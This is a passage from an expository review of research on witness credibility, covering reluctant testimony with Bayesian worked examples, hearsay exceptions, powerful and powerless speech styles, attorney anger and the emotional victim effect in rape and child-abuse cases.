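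The two kinds of reluctant testimony also seem to affect how closely people examine a speaker's arguments. In an experiment by Priester and Petty (1995), which Petty and colleagues summarise, people trusted a source who unexpectedly argued against his own interest, and the strength of his arguments then had less effect on their attitudes. This was clearest among people who did not much enjoy effortful thinking. People who enjoyed it examined the arguments regardless of the source. When a source went against his group's interest, however, the surprise made people examine his arguments more closely.

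If jurors behave the same way, the accountant's confession might lead some of them to stop checking his figures. His admission makes it less likely that he is lying, but he may still have misread a bank statement. Failing to check would do the most harm when the witness is honest but mistaken.

### How much a reluctant witness should count

Bayes' theorem shows when extra trust in a reluctant witness is justified. In this invented example, the partner took the money in 100 of 200 such disputes, so the judge begins at even odds. The woman's best friend, a partisan, would testify against him in 90 of the disputes where he took it and 60 of those where he did not. He is therefore guilty in 90 of the 150 disputes in which she testifies, and her testimony justifies a belief of 60% that he took the money.

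The accountant has much to lose, so the probability that he would come forward is only 0.5 if the partner took the money and 0.05 if the partner did not. He would testify in 50 of the true cases and 5 of the false ones, which justifies a belief of 91% (50 out of 55). He is less likely than the friend to support a true accusation, but his testimony is stronger because he would rarely support a false one. The likelihood ratio is 10 for his testimony and 1.5 for the friend's.

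Suppose that half of the witnesses who appear to be in the accountant's position are disguised partisans, like the accountant with a secret share in the money, and that this proportion is the same whether the accusation is true or false. In 400 disputes, 200 of them with a guilty partner, the disguised partisans would support 90 true accusations and 60 false ones, while the genuinely reluctant witnesses would support 50 true accusations and 5 false ones. Of the 205 accusations supported by a witness, 140 are true, so the justified confidence in such an accusation falls to 68%.

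That is closer to the figure for an open partisan than for a reluctant witness. Only half of the potential witnesses are disguised partisans, but partisans are keener to testify, so they make up 150 of the 205 who do, or 73%. If half of those who testified were disguised partisans, the justified belief would be about 75%.

| Witness | Chance of testifying if the accusation is true | Chance if it is false | Justified belief |
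|---|---|---|---|
| Open partisan | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Genuinely reluctant | 0.5 | 0.05 | 91% |
| Apparently reluctant, half in disguise | 0.7 | 0.325 | 68% |
| Objective, reliable | 0.9 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Objective, less reliable | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |

The last two rows show why the experiments on reluctant and objective sources need not conflict. A bank clerk who rarely makes mistakes deserves slightly more belief than the accountant, as Arnold and McCroskey's participants seemed to think. If she makes false accusations twice as often, the two deserve almost the same belief, as in Benoit and Kennedy's results. Either judgment can be rational, depending on how often people assume each kind of witness is wrong.

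The result for the accountant also depends on the probability that he would support a false accusation, which nobody can observe directly. If that probability is 0.1 instead of 0.05, the justified belief drops from 91% to 83%, and at 0.2 it drops to 71%. A juror who feels sure that "he'd never say that unless it were true" is estimating this probability, perhaps without having considered a grudge against the partner or a promise of immunity from prosecution.

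Judges also have to consider whether the claim itself is plausible. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, describe a model by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann in which a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one in effect flips a coin. Suppose a judge thinks a source is 50% likely to be reliable, and then hears it make a claim she had thought only 10% likely. Under this model, her belief in the claim should rise to 25%, while her trust in the source should fall to 17%. If she had thought the claim 90% likely, her trust in the source should rise to 64%.

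This is consistent with the finding that unexpected positions increase trust, because the two kinds of surprise are different. The accountant's testimony is surprising because of who is giving it, and few people in his position would accuse the partner falsely. A claim that the partner took the money by hypnotising the bank's staff would be surprising from anyone, and it would make the accountant less believable even if he lost his licence for making it.

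Collins and colleagues found that people revise their trust in roughly this way. Participants read that a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict had recommended something, such as plenty of fluids or valium, as one of the best remedies for a severe cough. They thought the source more reliable after an expected claim and less reliable after an unexpected one, and the source's reliability also affected how much they believed the claim.

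### Oaths and statements against interest

A legal system can also deter false testimony by punishing it. In the calculation, a credible threat of a perjury prosecution would lower the friend's 0.6 and make her testimony more valuable. But people may not notice such a threat, or may doubt it works. Nyhan (2010), in *The Limited Effects of Testimony on Political Persuasion*, tested whether political claims become more convincing when people hear that the speaker made them in testimony.

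In the first of Nyhan's four studies, interviewers telephoned 514 Americans. Some heard that White House officials had claimed in a press release that private retirement accounts would earn more than the existing Social Security system. Others heard that the officials had testified to this before Congress. Hearing about testimony changed support for the accounts by an estimated −0.11 on a scale where the unexplained variation between people has a standard deviation of 1, with a 90% interval from −0.33 to 0.10. Testimony had little overall effect on the other three issues either. In the later studies, Nyhan mentioned oaths explicitly, used court testimony as well as congressional hearings, and in one case added a picture of a speaker taking the oath, but testimony still rarely made a significant difference.

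An earlier experiment by the political scientist Arthur Lupia had found that sworn testimony made people's predictions about air traffic control more accurate, so the evidence is not entirely negative. Nyhan's participants also heard only a phrase about the testimony, and they may reasonably have still seen a White House official testifying for a White House policy as a partisan. His results suggest that people do not automatically give a speaker credit for facing a penalty. They are weaker evidence about how people judge a witness whose statement itself harms him.

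Federal courts in the United States generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the current hearing that a party offers to prove what it asserts, because jurors cannot watch a lawyer cross-examine the person who made it. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception if that person is unavailable and the statement was so contrary to his interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it to be true. The relevant interests are money, property, legal claims, and exposure to civil or criminal liability.

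If the accountant had died before the trial, the exception might let the woman use a letter in which he admitted approving the transfers. As in the calculation, the reasoning is that people would seldom make such statements if they were false. The rule depends wholly on the writer's position. The jurors would never see his face or hear his voice, and a letter full of apologies and hesitation would not qualify unless what it said could have harmed him.

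Some legal rules address the problem of disguised partisans. In a criminal case, a statement that exposes its maker to criminal liability also needs corroborating circumstances that clearly indicate it is trustworthy. Otherwise a defendant's friend who was already serving a life sentence could confess to the crime at almost no risk to himself. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), police had caught a man with cocaine in his car, and he admitted his own part while naming someone else as the owner. The Supreme Court held that the exception covers only the parts of a confession that incriminate the speaker. A person who confesses can combine a damaging truth with a convenient lie, and the damaging part makes the lie easier to believe.

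Congress also left out a proposed extension to statements that would expose the speaker to hatred, ridicule or disgrace, after a House committee judged that such statements lacked sufficient guarantees of reliability. The rule therefore doesn't cover a witness who merely embarrasses himself or betrays his friends. Similarly, the students who read Bill Johnston's essay did not trust him more for arguing against his own group.

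### What displayed reluctance could add

A witness's real interests are hard to change, but his manner is much easier to control. A formal model shows why this matters. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, represent a speaker with an agenda as someone who wants the listener to believe a particular state of affairs, w*, whether or not it is true. The persuasive value of an utterance u is:

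U(u; w*) = ln P(w* | u)

Here P(w* | u) is the probability that a listener who takes the utterance u at face value would assign to w* after hearing it, and ln is the natural logarithm. The speaker prefers the utterance that makes this probability highest.

The same formula applies to manner. A trusting juror who hears the woman's friend testify openly as a partisan reaches a belief of 60%, with a value of −0.51. If the friend passed for a reluctant witness by sighing and looking at the floor, the juror would reach 91%, and the value would rise to −0.10. A partisan who thinks only of persuasion will therefore always sigh. A juror who understands this should give the sigh no weight if she thinks every partisan can produce it. *Correction or Manipulation* (2026), a paper on how language models respond to pressure from users, makes the same point about what speakers say of themselves. Such claims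 are easy to make, so they carry little information when the speaker's interests may differ from the listener's.

In practice, feigning reluctance takes some skill, so displayed reluctance may still be weak evidence. Of the 205 witnesses in the earlier calculation, 55 were genuinely reluctant and 150 were partisans in disguise. Suppose that 80% of the genuinely reluctant witnesses and 40% of the partisans look reluctant, whether or not the accusation is true. Of the 104 witnesses who look reluctant, 76 are supporting a true accusation, so a juror should be 73% confident in an accusation from one of them. For the 101 who do not look reluctant, the figure is 63%. Seeing the witness's manner should thus move her only about 5 points in either direction from 68%. If she assumes that everyone who looks reluctant really is, she will reach 91%, which is 18 points too high.

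It is unclear whether jurors make that mistake. *Under the Influence* (2026) reviews evidence that people pay attention to incentives. For example, people find scientific research less credible when they learn that it was privately funded, and a Bayesian model that includes an adviser's motives describes people's use of advice better than alternative models do. But the paper also cites a 2026 study in which listeners were not vigilant about speakers who anticipated and exploited the listeners' reasoning. Feigned reluctance exploits jurors' reasoning in the same way, because it works only on jurors who know that reluctant witnesses deserve extra trust.

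No published experiment appears to have varied displayed reluctance while holding the witness's interest and the content of the testimony constant. In the experiments on reluctant sources, participants learned about each source's interests or allegiance from a description. These experiments therefore show that people respond to a reason for reluctance, but not whether displaying it has any effect.

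The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. An actor could play the accountant twice with the same script, once readily and once as if each answer pained him. The experimenter would divide the jurors who watched each recording into three groups. One group would learn that the accountant could lose his licence for testifying, another that he would receive a share of any money recovered, and the third would learn nothing about his interests. The experimenter would also have to check that the pained version did not make him sound unsure of his facts, as hesitant speech can.

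If jurors use the witness's manner to work out his interests, it should matter most in the groups that know nothing about those interests. Jurors who already know that the testimony could end his career learn little more about his motives from a pained look. If manner works by winning goodwill, as Antonius supposed, it should raise belief even among jurors who know what he stands to lose. But jurors who know that he will profit from the verdict may take his pained look for an act and believe him less than if he had answered readily.

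## The same words delivered differently

If the accountant sighs and pauses before each answer to show how much it pains him to accuse the partner, the jurors may decide that he isn't sure what happened. Research on speech styles suggests this risk is real, because listeners tend to think less of witnesses who hesitate.

### Powerful and powerless testimony

Much of this research grew out of a study of real trials. *Power of Language* (Conley, O'Barr and Lind, 1978) drew on more than 150 hours of tape, covering every criminal trial held in the Superior Court of Durham County, North Carolina, in the summer of 1974. It calls a witness's style "powerless" if it has many hedges ("I think", "sort of"), hesitations ("um", "well") and intensifiers ("very", "really"), and "powerful" if it has few. The names refer to the social status each style suggests.

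Erickson, Lind, Johnson and O'Barr (1978) compared the two styles in an experiment, and listeners thought better of the witness who used the powerful one. *Expert Witness Confidence and Juror Personality* (Cramer, Brodsky and DeCoster, 2009) summarises O'Barr's later account of the research, in which mock jurors rated men and women who used the powerful style as more convincing, truthful, competent, intelligent and trustworthy.

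These findings concern impressions of the witness rather than verdicts. *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987) also measured something closer to a verdict, which was how guilty listeners thought the defendant was. In this simulated trial, a speaker who hedged and hesitated little seemed the most authoritative and attractive, and hedging and hesitation also affected listeners' judgments of guilt.

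The styles also differ in what they claim. "I think he moved the money on Friday" is a weaker claim than "He moved the money on Friday," and a juror should give it less weight. Intensifiers complicate this explanation, because "I'm really very sure" is literally a stronger claim than "I'm sure" but belongs to the powerless style. An experimenter who changes hedges, intensifiers and hesitations together cannot tell how much of the effect comes from weaker claims and how much from the impression of a weak speaker. Hesitations are the best test of manner alone, because adding "um" doesn't change the claim.

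Emotional wording raises the same difficulty. Healy, Miller and Yang (2025), in *Words Matter*, gave 273 people a lawyer's closing statement in a civil case and varied whether its descriptions were positive or negative, and concrete or abstract. The negative, concrete version mentioned "cancer-causing" chemicals, while the negative, abstract version called them "health-hazardous". If jurors react differently to the two phrases, they may be responding sensibly to the fact that cancer is worse than most health hazards.

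A witness who wants to look reluctant may look unsure instead, because a pause can mean either "I don't want to say this" or "I don't really know". Suppose that 30 of every 100 hesitant witnesses are pained and 70 are unsure of their facts. If 91% of the pained witnesses are right, as in the earlier example of the accountant, and 55% of the unsure ones are, then about 66 of the 100 are right. A juror who cannot tell the two kinds apart should therefore give any hesitant witness about a 66% chance of being right, so the pained witness loses most of the extra belief that his reluctance deserves.

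Hesitation probably hurts some speakers more than others. In *The Effects of Powerful and Powerless Speech Styles and Speaker Expertise*, the effect of hesitations on listeners' attitudes depended on how expert the speaker was. Listeners may judge an accountant who stumbles over a bank statement differently from a nervous neighbour who does the same.

### How confident an expert should sound

Cramer, Brodsky and DeCoster tested a wider range of confidence on 299 American psychology students. The students watched a prosecution expert testify that a convicted murderer was likely to be violent again. In the low-confidence version, his voice quivered, he lost the thread of his sentences, and he asked the lawyer to repeat questions. In the medium version, he spoke steadily and said he was "reasonably certain". In the high version, he spoke loudly and fast, leaned forward, and said he was "certain".

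The students found the medium version the most credible, followed by the high version, with the low version far behind. The study's test statistics imply that the version a student watched accounted for about half of the variation in ratings of the expert's knowledge, a third for his trustworthiness and only 9% for his likability. Nervousness seems to have hurt him mainly by making him look ignorant, and the hesitant accountant faces the same danger.

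The evidence that an expert can sound too confident is weaker. The gap between the medium and high versions was fairly small, and the students did not reliably rate the high version as more confident. Something else may have put them off, such as the speed, the leaning forward or the claim itself. Nobody can be certain that a particular man will commit another crime, so students who marked down the expert for claiming certainty may have been judging his argument rather than his manner. Lawyers might still push experts towards certainty. In an earlier study that Cramer and colleagues cite, judges and lawyers preferred experts who were highly confident and drew definite conclusions.

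The students also rated how likely they would be to recommend a death sentence. Those who found the expert more knowledgeable and trustworthy were more likely to recommend one, while ratings of his confidence and likability did not help predict the recommendation after the researchers controlled for the other ratings. These are correlations between opinions that students formed while watching the same film, and students who already favoured execution may have thought better of an expert who gave them a reason for it. Cramer and colleagues randomly assigned students to the three versions, so they could have compared the death-sentence ratings across versions directly, but they do not report such a comparison.

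### Trying to persuade by voice alone

Experiments with product reviews have isolated the effect of the voice much better than studies of courtroom testimony have. Van Zant and Berger (2019), in *How the Voice Persuades*, had people record the same script twice, once as they would normally read it and once in whatever way they thought would persuade a listener. The speakers could not change the words, and they could win a $50 gift card if they were persuasive. Each listener heard one recording and gave an opinion on a scale from 1 to 7.

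| What the speaker recommended | Listeners | Normal voice | Persuasive voice | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A television | 713 | 5.01 | 5.17 | 0.15 |
| A television, with half the speakers admitting that they wanted to convince the listener | 1,104 | 4.78 | 4.98 | 0.18 |
| A short task, in a review the speaker had written | 1,086 | 4.51 | 4.86 | 0.28 |

These effects are small. Even at 0.28, the average listener who heard the persuasive voice was more favourable than only about 61% of those who heard the normal one. The 95% interval for the first result, 0.001 to 0.29, barely excludes zero, but the three experiments together make a chance finding unlikely.

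In a fourth experiment, Van Zant and Berger played recordings by one man and one woman to 1,313 people, who then chose between the task the speaker recommended and an alternative. The persuasive voice raised the share who followed the recommendation from 76% to 81%. This choice is the closest these studies come to a verdict, but little was at stake, since a bad choice only meant spending a few minutes guessing emotions from faces instead of from postures. Because there were only two speakers, the result may also partly reflect their individual abilities.

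Listeners noticed that the persuasive speakers were trying to persuade them, but were swayed anyway. In the fourth experiment, they also rated those speakers as more sincere (5.61 against 5.10). In the first experiment, half the listeners read a notice that the manufacturer had paid for the review. The notice made them like the television less, but the persuasive voice helped about as much with the notice as without it. The same was true in the second experiment when the speaker admitted wanting to convince them.

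This complicates the prediction that jurors will not be swayed by an accountant who stands to share in the recovered money. They may trust him less once they hear about the money but still respond to his tone. The evidence for this is not strong, because these experiments could not reliably detect an effect of 0.15 shrinking by half.

Van Zant and Berger attribute the results to confidence. The persuasive voice made speakers sound more confident, and listeners inferred that they liked the task more (5.34 against 4.61). That inference was unfounded, because the same person with the same opinion had made both recordings, and the extra enthusiasm came from the instruction to persuade. In Bayesian terms, the tone had a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not have swayed anyone. Outside the laboratory, people who love a product probably sound more enthusiastic about it, so the listeners may have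 applied a sensible rule in an experiment designed to make it fail.

In a product review, the speaker's liking for the product is most of the evidence. A warmer voice therefore gave listeners, in effect, a stronger recommendation, even though the script was the same. Jurors hearing a witness to a bank transfer, by contrast, want to know what happened, not how he felt about it.

### Volume and speed

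People who tried to persuade generally spoke louder and at a higher pitch, and they varied their volume more. Only volume and its variation predicted listeners' attitudes. The difference in volume was small, averaging about one decibel in a follow-up with clip-on microphones. Still, the result fits poorly with the soft voice that Cicero's Antonius recommended to reluctant accusers. Antonius, however, wanted to win goodwill before an attack, and the television reviewers were not attacking anyone.

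Speakers in the first three experiments also talked slightly faster when they tried to persuade, but speed had no detectable effect on attitudes. Miller, Maruyama, Beaber and Valone (1976) used trained speakers to deliver a message at different speeds and found that faster speech was more persuasive. Van Zant and Berger suggest that the difference in topic may explain the conflicting results. Listeners associate fast speech with competence, which matters more when they want an accurate answer to a factual question than when they want to know whether somebody liked a television.

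A witness gives factual answers, so on this account he should speak quickly. But in a 1983 study by Woodall and Burgoon, which Cramer and colleagues review, slow speakers seemed calmer, more honest and more trustworthy, while fast speakers seemed more dynamic. The accountant needs jurors to think that he knows the facts and is telling the truth, and speaking faster or slower could help with one impression but hurt the other. None of this work on speed measured verdicts. Listeners may also understand less of the argument at very high speeds, in which case an experiment would no longer test manner alone.

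### Whether delivery can outweigh content

The third experiment on reviews appears to support Quintilian's claim that delivery matters more than content. Van Zant and Berger told some speakers to write their reviews persuasively and let others write as they liked. Telling speakers to speak persuasively helped, but telling them to write persuasively did not (4.65 with the instruction, 4.73 without it).

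This shows only that the speakers couldn't improve their arguments on request. They wrote three to six sentences about a trivial task, and nobody had established that the "persuasive" reviews contained better reasons. In the Missouri experiment, which used arguments prepared in advance, argument quality had an effect of roughly 0.7. The two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but nothing here suggests that an ordinary change of voice could offset an effect that large.

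The "Doctor Fox" lecture, which people often cite as proof that delivery alone can sway an audience, did not isolate the effect of delivery. Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly (1973) hired an actor, introduced him to audiences of educators and clinicians as an expert called Dr Myron L. Fox, and had him give a lively lecture with almost no real content. The audiences seemed to like it. As later critics pointed out, however, nobody heard the same lecture read dully, or a sound lecture delivered with the same charm. The audiences may have been responding to the actor's delivery, his invented credentials or ordinary politeness towards a guest. Their enjoyment also doesn't show that they believed the lecture, let alone that a judge would decide a case because of one like it.

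### Angry advocates

A lawyer's anger should carry even less weight than a witness's confidence. The lawyer usually didn't see the events, and a lawyer who has learned to show anger in closing arguments will show it whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. American trial lawyers are nevertheless taught that anger shows conviction and wins credibility.

Salerno, Phalen and colleagues (2018), in *Closing with emotion*, tested this advice in three experiments with 113, 220 and 273 participants. Male and female actors, who had rehearsed to show comparable emotion, delivered the same closing argument in a gruesome murder case either neutrally or angrily. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *Closing with Emotion*, a summary of the research, anger made participants more willing to hire a male attorney and less willing to hire a female one. They explained their choices by describing the angry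 man as powerful and speaking with conviction, and the angry woman as shrill and obnoxious.

The first two experiments used the same four videos, apparently with one man and one woman, so a dislike of that woman's angry voice could have produced the whole pattern. The third is more convincing because it used three men and three women. Its participants also judged how effectively the attorneys argued the case, and anger again helped the men and hurt the women. But the summary includes no verdicts, and a juror can refuse to hire a lawyer she finds grating and still be persuaded that the defendant did it.

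In *Traditional Gender Roles and Backlash Against Female Attorneys Expressing Anger in Court*, Salerno and Phalen (2019) reanalyzed the data from the second and third experiments and found the bias against angry women among the participants most likely to endorse traditional gender roles. This analysis suggests who holds the bias, but because it uses the same participants, it does not independently confirm that the bias exists.

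Anger from a fellow juror has produced a similar pattern. ASU News' *Study shows angry men gain influence and angry women lose influence* describes an experiment by Salerno and Peter-Hagene with 210 mock jurors in a simulated deliberation. Men who argued angrily gained influence over the others, while women who made the same arguments just as angrily lost it. A simulated deliberation is closer to a verdict than a hiring decision is, but a juror's anger may show the others how strongly she holds her view, which a hired advocate's anger does not.

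Choi, Nuñez and Wilkowski (2022), in *The influence of attorney anger on juror decision making*, collected verdicts from 455 people eligible for jury service. The participants heard a recording of a male or female prosecutor's closing statement, delivered with authentic anger, inauthentic anger or no anger. Authentic anger made them angrier, and angrier participants were more likely to convict. It also made the prosecutor seem more competent, and participants who rated the prosecutor as more competent were more likely to convict. It did not make the prosecutor seem more trustworthy, and the prosecutor's gender made no reliable difference.

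The results fit two of the ancient predictions fairly well: a speaker's emotion works by spreading to the judge, and real feeling persuades better than imitation. Stetson University's *The Virology of Authentic Anger* (2022), a commentary on the experiment, connects the results to research on mimicry, in which people tend to copy others' emotions unless they seem fake. The trial was simulated, though, so "authentic" probably describes how the anger sounded more than what the speaker felt, and a good actor might do as well as an outraged prosecutor.

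The evidence that the prosecutor's anger led to convictions by making jurors angry is also weaker than it looks. Choi and colleagues asked jurors how angry they were only after they had given their verdicts. Jurors who had just voted to convict may have felt angrier at the defendant as a result, or may have reported more anger because it fit their vote. Random assignment shows that the prosecutor's delivery affected the jurors' reported anger, but not that their anger caused the convictions, because the researchers did not assign jurors to be angry.

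It is harder to explain why gender mattered so much in one set of experiments and so little in the other. The difference between hiring and convicting cannot fully explain it, because in the later study anger made both female and male prosecutors seem more competent. JD Supra's *Show Some (Authentic) Anger in Closing* raises the possibility that times are changing, but the two papers appeared only four years apart. Choi and colleagues used only audio, which may have weakened the jurors' reactions to an angry woman. Their sample may also have included fewer people with traditional views about gender. An experiment that presented the same attorneys on video and in audio alone, and collected both verdicts and hiring decisions, could separate most of these explanations.

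## Complainants who show distress

Unlike a lawyer, a complainant describes a crime that she says was committed against her, and many people expect her to be visibly upset. Psychologists call the tendency to believe distressed complainants more than composed ones the emotional victim effect.

Researchers have studied the effect of complainants' distress mostly in rape cases, which often set one person's word against another's. According to the University of Queensland's *Emotional rape victims seen as more believable* (2019), the complainant knows the defendant in up to 88% of these cases, and her testimony about consent is then critical.

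### The standard experiment

In *The importance of being earnest*, Kaufmann, Drevland and colleagues (2002) filmed a professional actress playing a rape victim. She told two stories, one a strong case of rape and the other less strong, each as a continuous account rather than in answer to questions. She told each story in three ways: with emotion that suited it, with no emotion, and with emotion that did not suit it. Each participant watched one of the six videos.

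The complainant's emotion strongly affected how credible participants found her, but the story did not. The story and the emotion contributed equally to participants' estimates of the probability of a guilty verdict.

The results do not quite support Kaufmann and colleagues' conclusion that credibility depends on how a witness speaks and not on what she says. Participants found the two stories equally credible, and they may have been right. A woman whose attacker never threatened her may have a weaker legal case than one whose attacker held a knife, but she is no more likely to be lying. Participants did take the difference into account in their verdicts.

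Other participants read a transcript instead of watching a video. Viewers found the woman less credible than these readers did when she was calm or showed the wrong emotion. This suggests that the gap between the videos arose mainly because calm lowered her credibility, rather than because distress raised it. But the readers may have imagined a distressed woman, in which case the transcript was not a neutral baseline.

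Wessel, Drevland and colleagues (2006), in *Credibility of the Emotional Witness*, showed three videos of this kind to Norwegian court judges and compared their ratings with those of lay people. The actress's emotion influenced the lay people, but it affected neither the judges' credibility ratings nor their votes for a guilty verdict. Wessel and colleagues discuss professional expertise as the explanation. Judges may have learned from experience that complainants behave in many ways. They also know that they are supposed to ignore displays of emotion, and may have been more careful to do so in front of researchers than in court.

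Jurors also differ from most research participants in that they discuss the case before they decide. Dahl, Enemo and colleagues (2007), in *Displayed emotions and witness credibility*, had mock juries of five to seven people watch one of the three videos and agree on their answers to a short questionnaire. The jurors then answered it again, alone and anonymously. A control group answered it without discussion.

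The actress's emotion strongly influenced the control group, but discussion greatly reduced its effect, and the reduction lasted when the jurors answered alone. Experiments on mock jurors who decide alone may therefore exaggerate the effect of emotion in real trials. The juries' ratings moved towards those the control group gave the calm woman, so discussion seems to have narrowed the gap largely by making the distressed woman less credible rather than the calm one more so.

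### The meta-analysis and a preregistered test

Nitschke, McKimmie and Vanman (2019), in *A meta-analysis of the emotional victim effect for female adult rape complainants*, combined 20 studies with 3,128 participants, including mock jurors, members of the public, and professionals such as police officers and judges. Distress increased credibility by what they call a small to moderate amount, conventionally a d of about 0.2 to 0.5.

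Researchers publish experiments that find an effect more readily than those that don't, so published studies can suggest an effect that does not exist. Nitschke and colleagues checked for this with a p-curve, which shows how the p-values below 0.05 are distributed. If distress made no difference and the published results were significant only by chance, values between 0.04 and 0.05 should be as common as values below 0.01. A real effect produces mostly very low values. Nitschke and colleagues concluded that reporting bias was unlikely to explain the effect. A p-curve can't rule out that the average effect in the published studies is too large, though, because including unpublished studies that found no effect would lower it.

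Participants who read about the complainant did not differ reliably from those who watched her. If that is right, reading that she sobbed has about the same effect as seeing her sob, and the effect does not depend on a skilled performance.

The meta-analysis also found no reliable difference between professionals and prospective jurors, and the University of Queensland reports that judges, police officers and trainees were all influenced. This seems to contradict Wessel and colleagues, but a group that combines police officers with judges can show an effect even if the judges resist it. The meta-analysis is therefore only weak evidence that judges in general are influenced. Wessel's result is also weak evidence that they are immune, because it comes from one experiment with one actress.

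The same three researchers later tested whether a judge's explanation of trauma changes how people respond to a complainant's emotion, in *The effect of trauma education judicial instructions on decisions about complainant credibility* (Nitschke, McKimmie and Vanman, 2023). They preregistered the experiment, meaning that they recorded their planned analyses in advance. In the preregistered analysis, the complainant's emotion affected ratings of the defendant's guilt (d = 0.17, interval 0.03 to 0.32), but its effect on her credibility was not significant (d = 0.14).

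The guilt result had a p-value of 0.014, which most psychologists would accept as evidence of an effect. The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how likely the data are under two hypotheses, in this case that emotion affects the ratings and that it does not. A Bayes factor of 1 favours neither hypothesis, and theirs was 0.82, so the data barely favoured either. The two methods can disagree because the Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the first hypothesis predicts. A tiny effect may fit "no effect" about as well as it fits a theory that predicts a bigger one.

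Together, the meta-analysis and the preregistered experiment make a true average near 0.2 more plausible than one near 0.5. Preregistration leaves researchers less room to select favourable analyses. Still, one experiment does not refute twenty others, and the top of its interval is well within the range that the meta-analysis suggests.

### From credibility to verdicts

A juror can find a complainant more credible and still acquit, because a criminal conviction requires near certainty. In *Mock Juror Perceptions of a Male or Female Adult Rape Victim Crying* (2024), crying made mock jurors more favourable to the complainant, and a statistical model linked crying to guilty verdicts through the complainant's credibility. *The Impact of Victim Demeanor on Jurors' Perceptions of a Sexual Harassment* (2023) found a similar link between demeanour, credibility and trial outcomes. These models don't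 establish whether the credibility ratings led to the verdicts or followed from them.

This table shows how many verdicts could change with effects of this size if jurors' inclination to convict follows a bell-shaped curve and each juror votes guilty when hers passes a fixed point. The starting percentages are invented.

| Jurors who vote guilty when she is calm | When she is distressed, if d = 0.17 | When she is distressed, if d = 0.5 |
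|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 22% |
| 50% | 57% | 69% |
| 80% | 84% | 91% |

According to the University of Queensland, an average of 9% of the rapes that people report to the police in Europe, Australia and the United States lead to a trial. Nitschke suggests that reactions to calm complainants may be one reason so few do. Small effects could accumulate over several decisions. If three officials in turn each had a 50% chance of continuing with a calm complainant's case and a 57% chance with a distressed one's, 12.5% of the calm complainants and about 18.5% of the distressed ones would reach trial. That would be a serious inequality, but it would not explain most of the cases that never reach trial.

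### Expectations and compassion

Psychologists have proposed two main explanations for the effect, both described in *Are sad children more believable?* (Rowsell and Colloff, 2021), a review of research on child complainants. The first is expectancy violation. People usually expect a victim to be sad or distressed, and they attribute a complainant's behaviour to the crime if it fits that expectation, or to something about her, such as dishonesty, if it does not. The second is compassion. A distressed person arouses sympathy, which makes people more willing to believe her, much as Quintilian supposed.

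An observer who expects victims to show distress, and so doubts a calm complainant, may be reasoning well from a false belief about how victims behave. Suppose she thinks that 80% of genuine complainants cry and 40% of false ones do. Calm would then be three times as common among false complainants (60% against 20%), and she would be right to count it heavily against a complainant. Compassion would not justify the same judgement, because feeling sorry for someone is not evidence about what happened.

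Ask and Landström tested both explanations in a 2010 paper subtitled "Expectancy violation and affective response mediate the emotional victim effect". A complainant's emotion seemed to affect her credibility partly by matching what observers expected and partly by arousing feeling in them.

Landström and colleagues (2015), in *Children's testimony and the emotional victim effect*, reached the same conclusion from two experiments with 155 and 86 law students. The students watched a child give either an emotional or a neutral account of being harassed. They found the emotional child more credible and truthful, and their expectations and compassion both seemed to contribute. Changing the camera angle made no difference.

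As with the angry prosecutors, the feelings may result from the judgment rather than cause it. An observer who believes a child may decide afterwards that the child behaved as expected.

Studies of people's prior expectations avoid part of this problem. Hackett, Day and Mohr (2008), in *Expectancy Violation and Perceptions of Rape Victim Credibility*, found that a rape victim's emotional expressiveness had no significant overall effect, but that its effect depended on what the observer expected of a victim. Bosma, Mulder and Pemberton (2018), in *Observer reactions to emotional victims of serious crimes*, likewise found that victims lost credibility when their emotions clashed with participants' existing expectations.

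Expectations also explain better than compassion why extreme distress can backfire. In a 2003 experiment by Golding and colleagues, which Rowsell and Colloff review, 150 students read a summary of a sexual assault trial and saw a courtroom drawing of the complainant, a girl. They believed her more, and convicted more often, when she was teary than when she was calm or crying hysterically. Guilty verdicts did not differ significantly between the calm and hysterical versions. If compassion simply rose with distress, the students should have believed the girl most, and convicted most often, when she was hysterical.

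Tears may also help only some complainants. Schuller, McKimmie and colleagues found that mock jurors considered a tearful complainant's claim more valid only when she fitted gender stereotypes. This could be because people compare a complainant with a whole picture of a victim, in which crying is just one detail. It could also be because they feel more compassion for a woman who behaves as they think women should.

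Rowsell and Colloff treat reliance on demeanour as heuristic processing. If that fully explained it, people who thought more carefully should be less affected by demeanour. Nitschke, McKimmie and Vanman tested this in a 2022 experiment with 901 mock jurors (summarised in the University of Newcastle staff profile *Dr Faye Nitschke*). The experiment varied whether the evidence was ambiguous or strong, whether the complainant was distressed or unemotional, and whether the instructions encouraged more or less careful thought.

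The researchers predicted that the complainant's demeanour would influence motivated jurors when the evidence was ambiguous but not when it was strong. They found partial support, and demeanour seemed to affect which kinds of evidence jurors attended to. Chaiken similarly suggested that hard-working judges rely on the source when arguments are thin. Asking jurors to concentrate may therefore do little to reduce the influence of demeanour when the evidence is ambiguous.

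### Children

Rowsell and Colloff review eight experiments on child complainants, with 2,148 participants in total, mostly students. The experiments covered sexual assault, physical abuse and harassment. Rowsell and Colloff say that sadness increased the child's credibility in all eight, though the details are less uniform.

One of the studies, from 2016, found no significant difference between a sad child and a neutral one, so it combined the two and compared them with angry and happy children. In another from the same year, which had 465 participants, the neutral child was almost as credible as the sad one. Both studies showed more clearly that anger or cheerfulness made a child less credible. A 2013 experiment tested students and child protection workers. Despite the workers' experience with abused children, both groups believed the sad child most, followed by the neutral child, the angry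 child and, well behind, the happy one.

The evidence also varies in quality. One experiment had only 31 participants. In another, 354 students saw photographs of children showing low, medium or high sadness. The main finding Rowsell and Colloff report from it is that students who *judged* a child to be sadder found the child more believable. The researchers had not assigned those judgments, so some students may have seen more sadness in a child because they already believed the story.

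Rowsell and Colloff included only published studies and did not combine the results into an average effect. Based on their review, the effect likely extends to children, but the review cannot show whether it is larger or smaller for children than for women.

### Male complainants and other crimes

Landström and colleagues also tested the effect with a man who said he had been assaulted. 81 law students saw him behave either emotionally or neutrally, either live or on video. His emotion had no detectable effect on his credibility, but students who saw him live found him more truthful.

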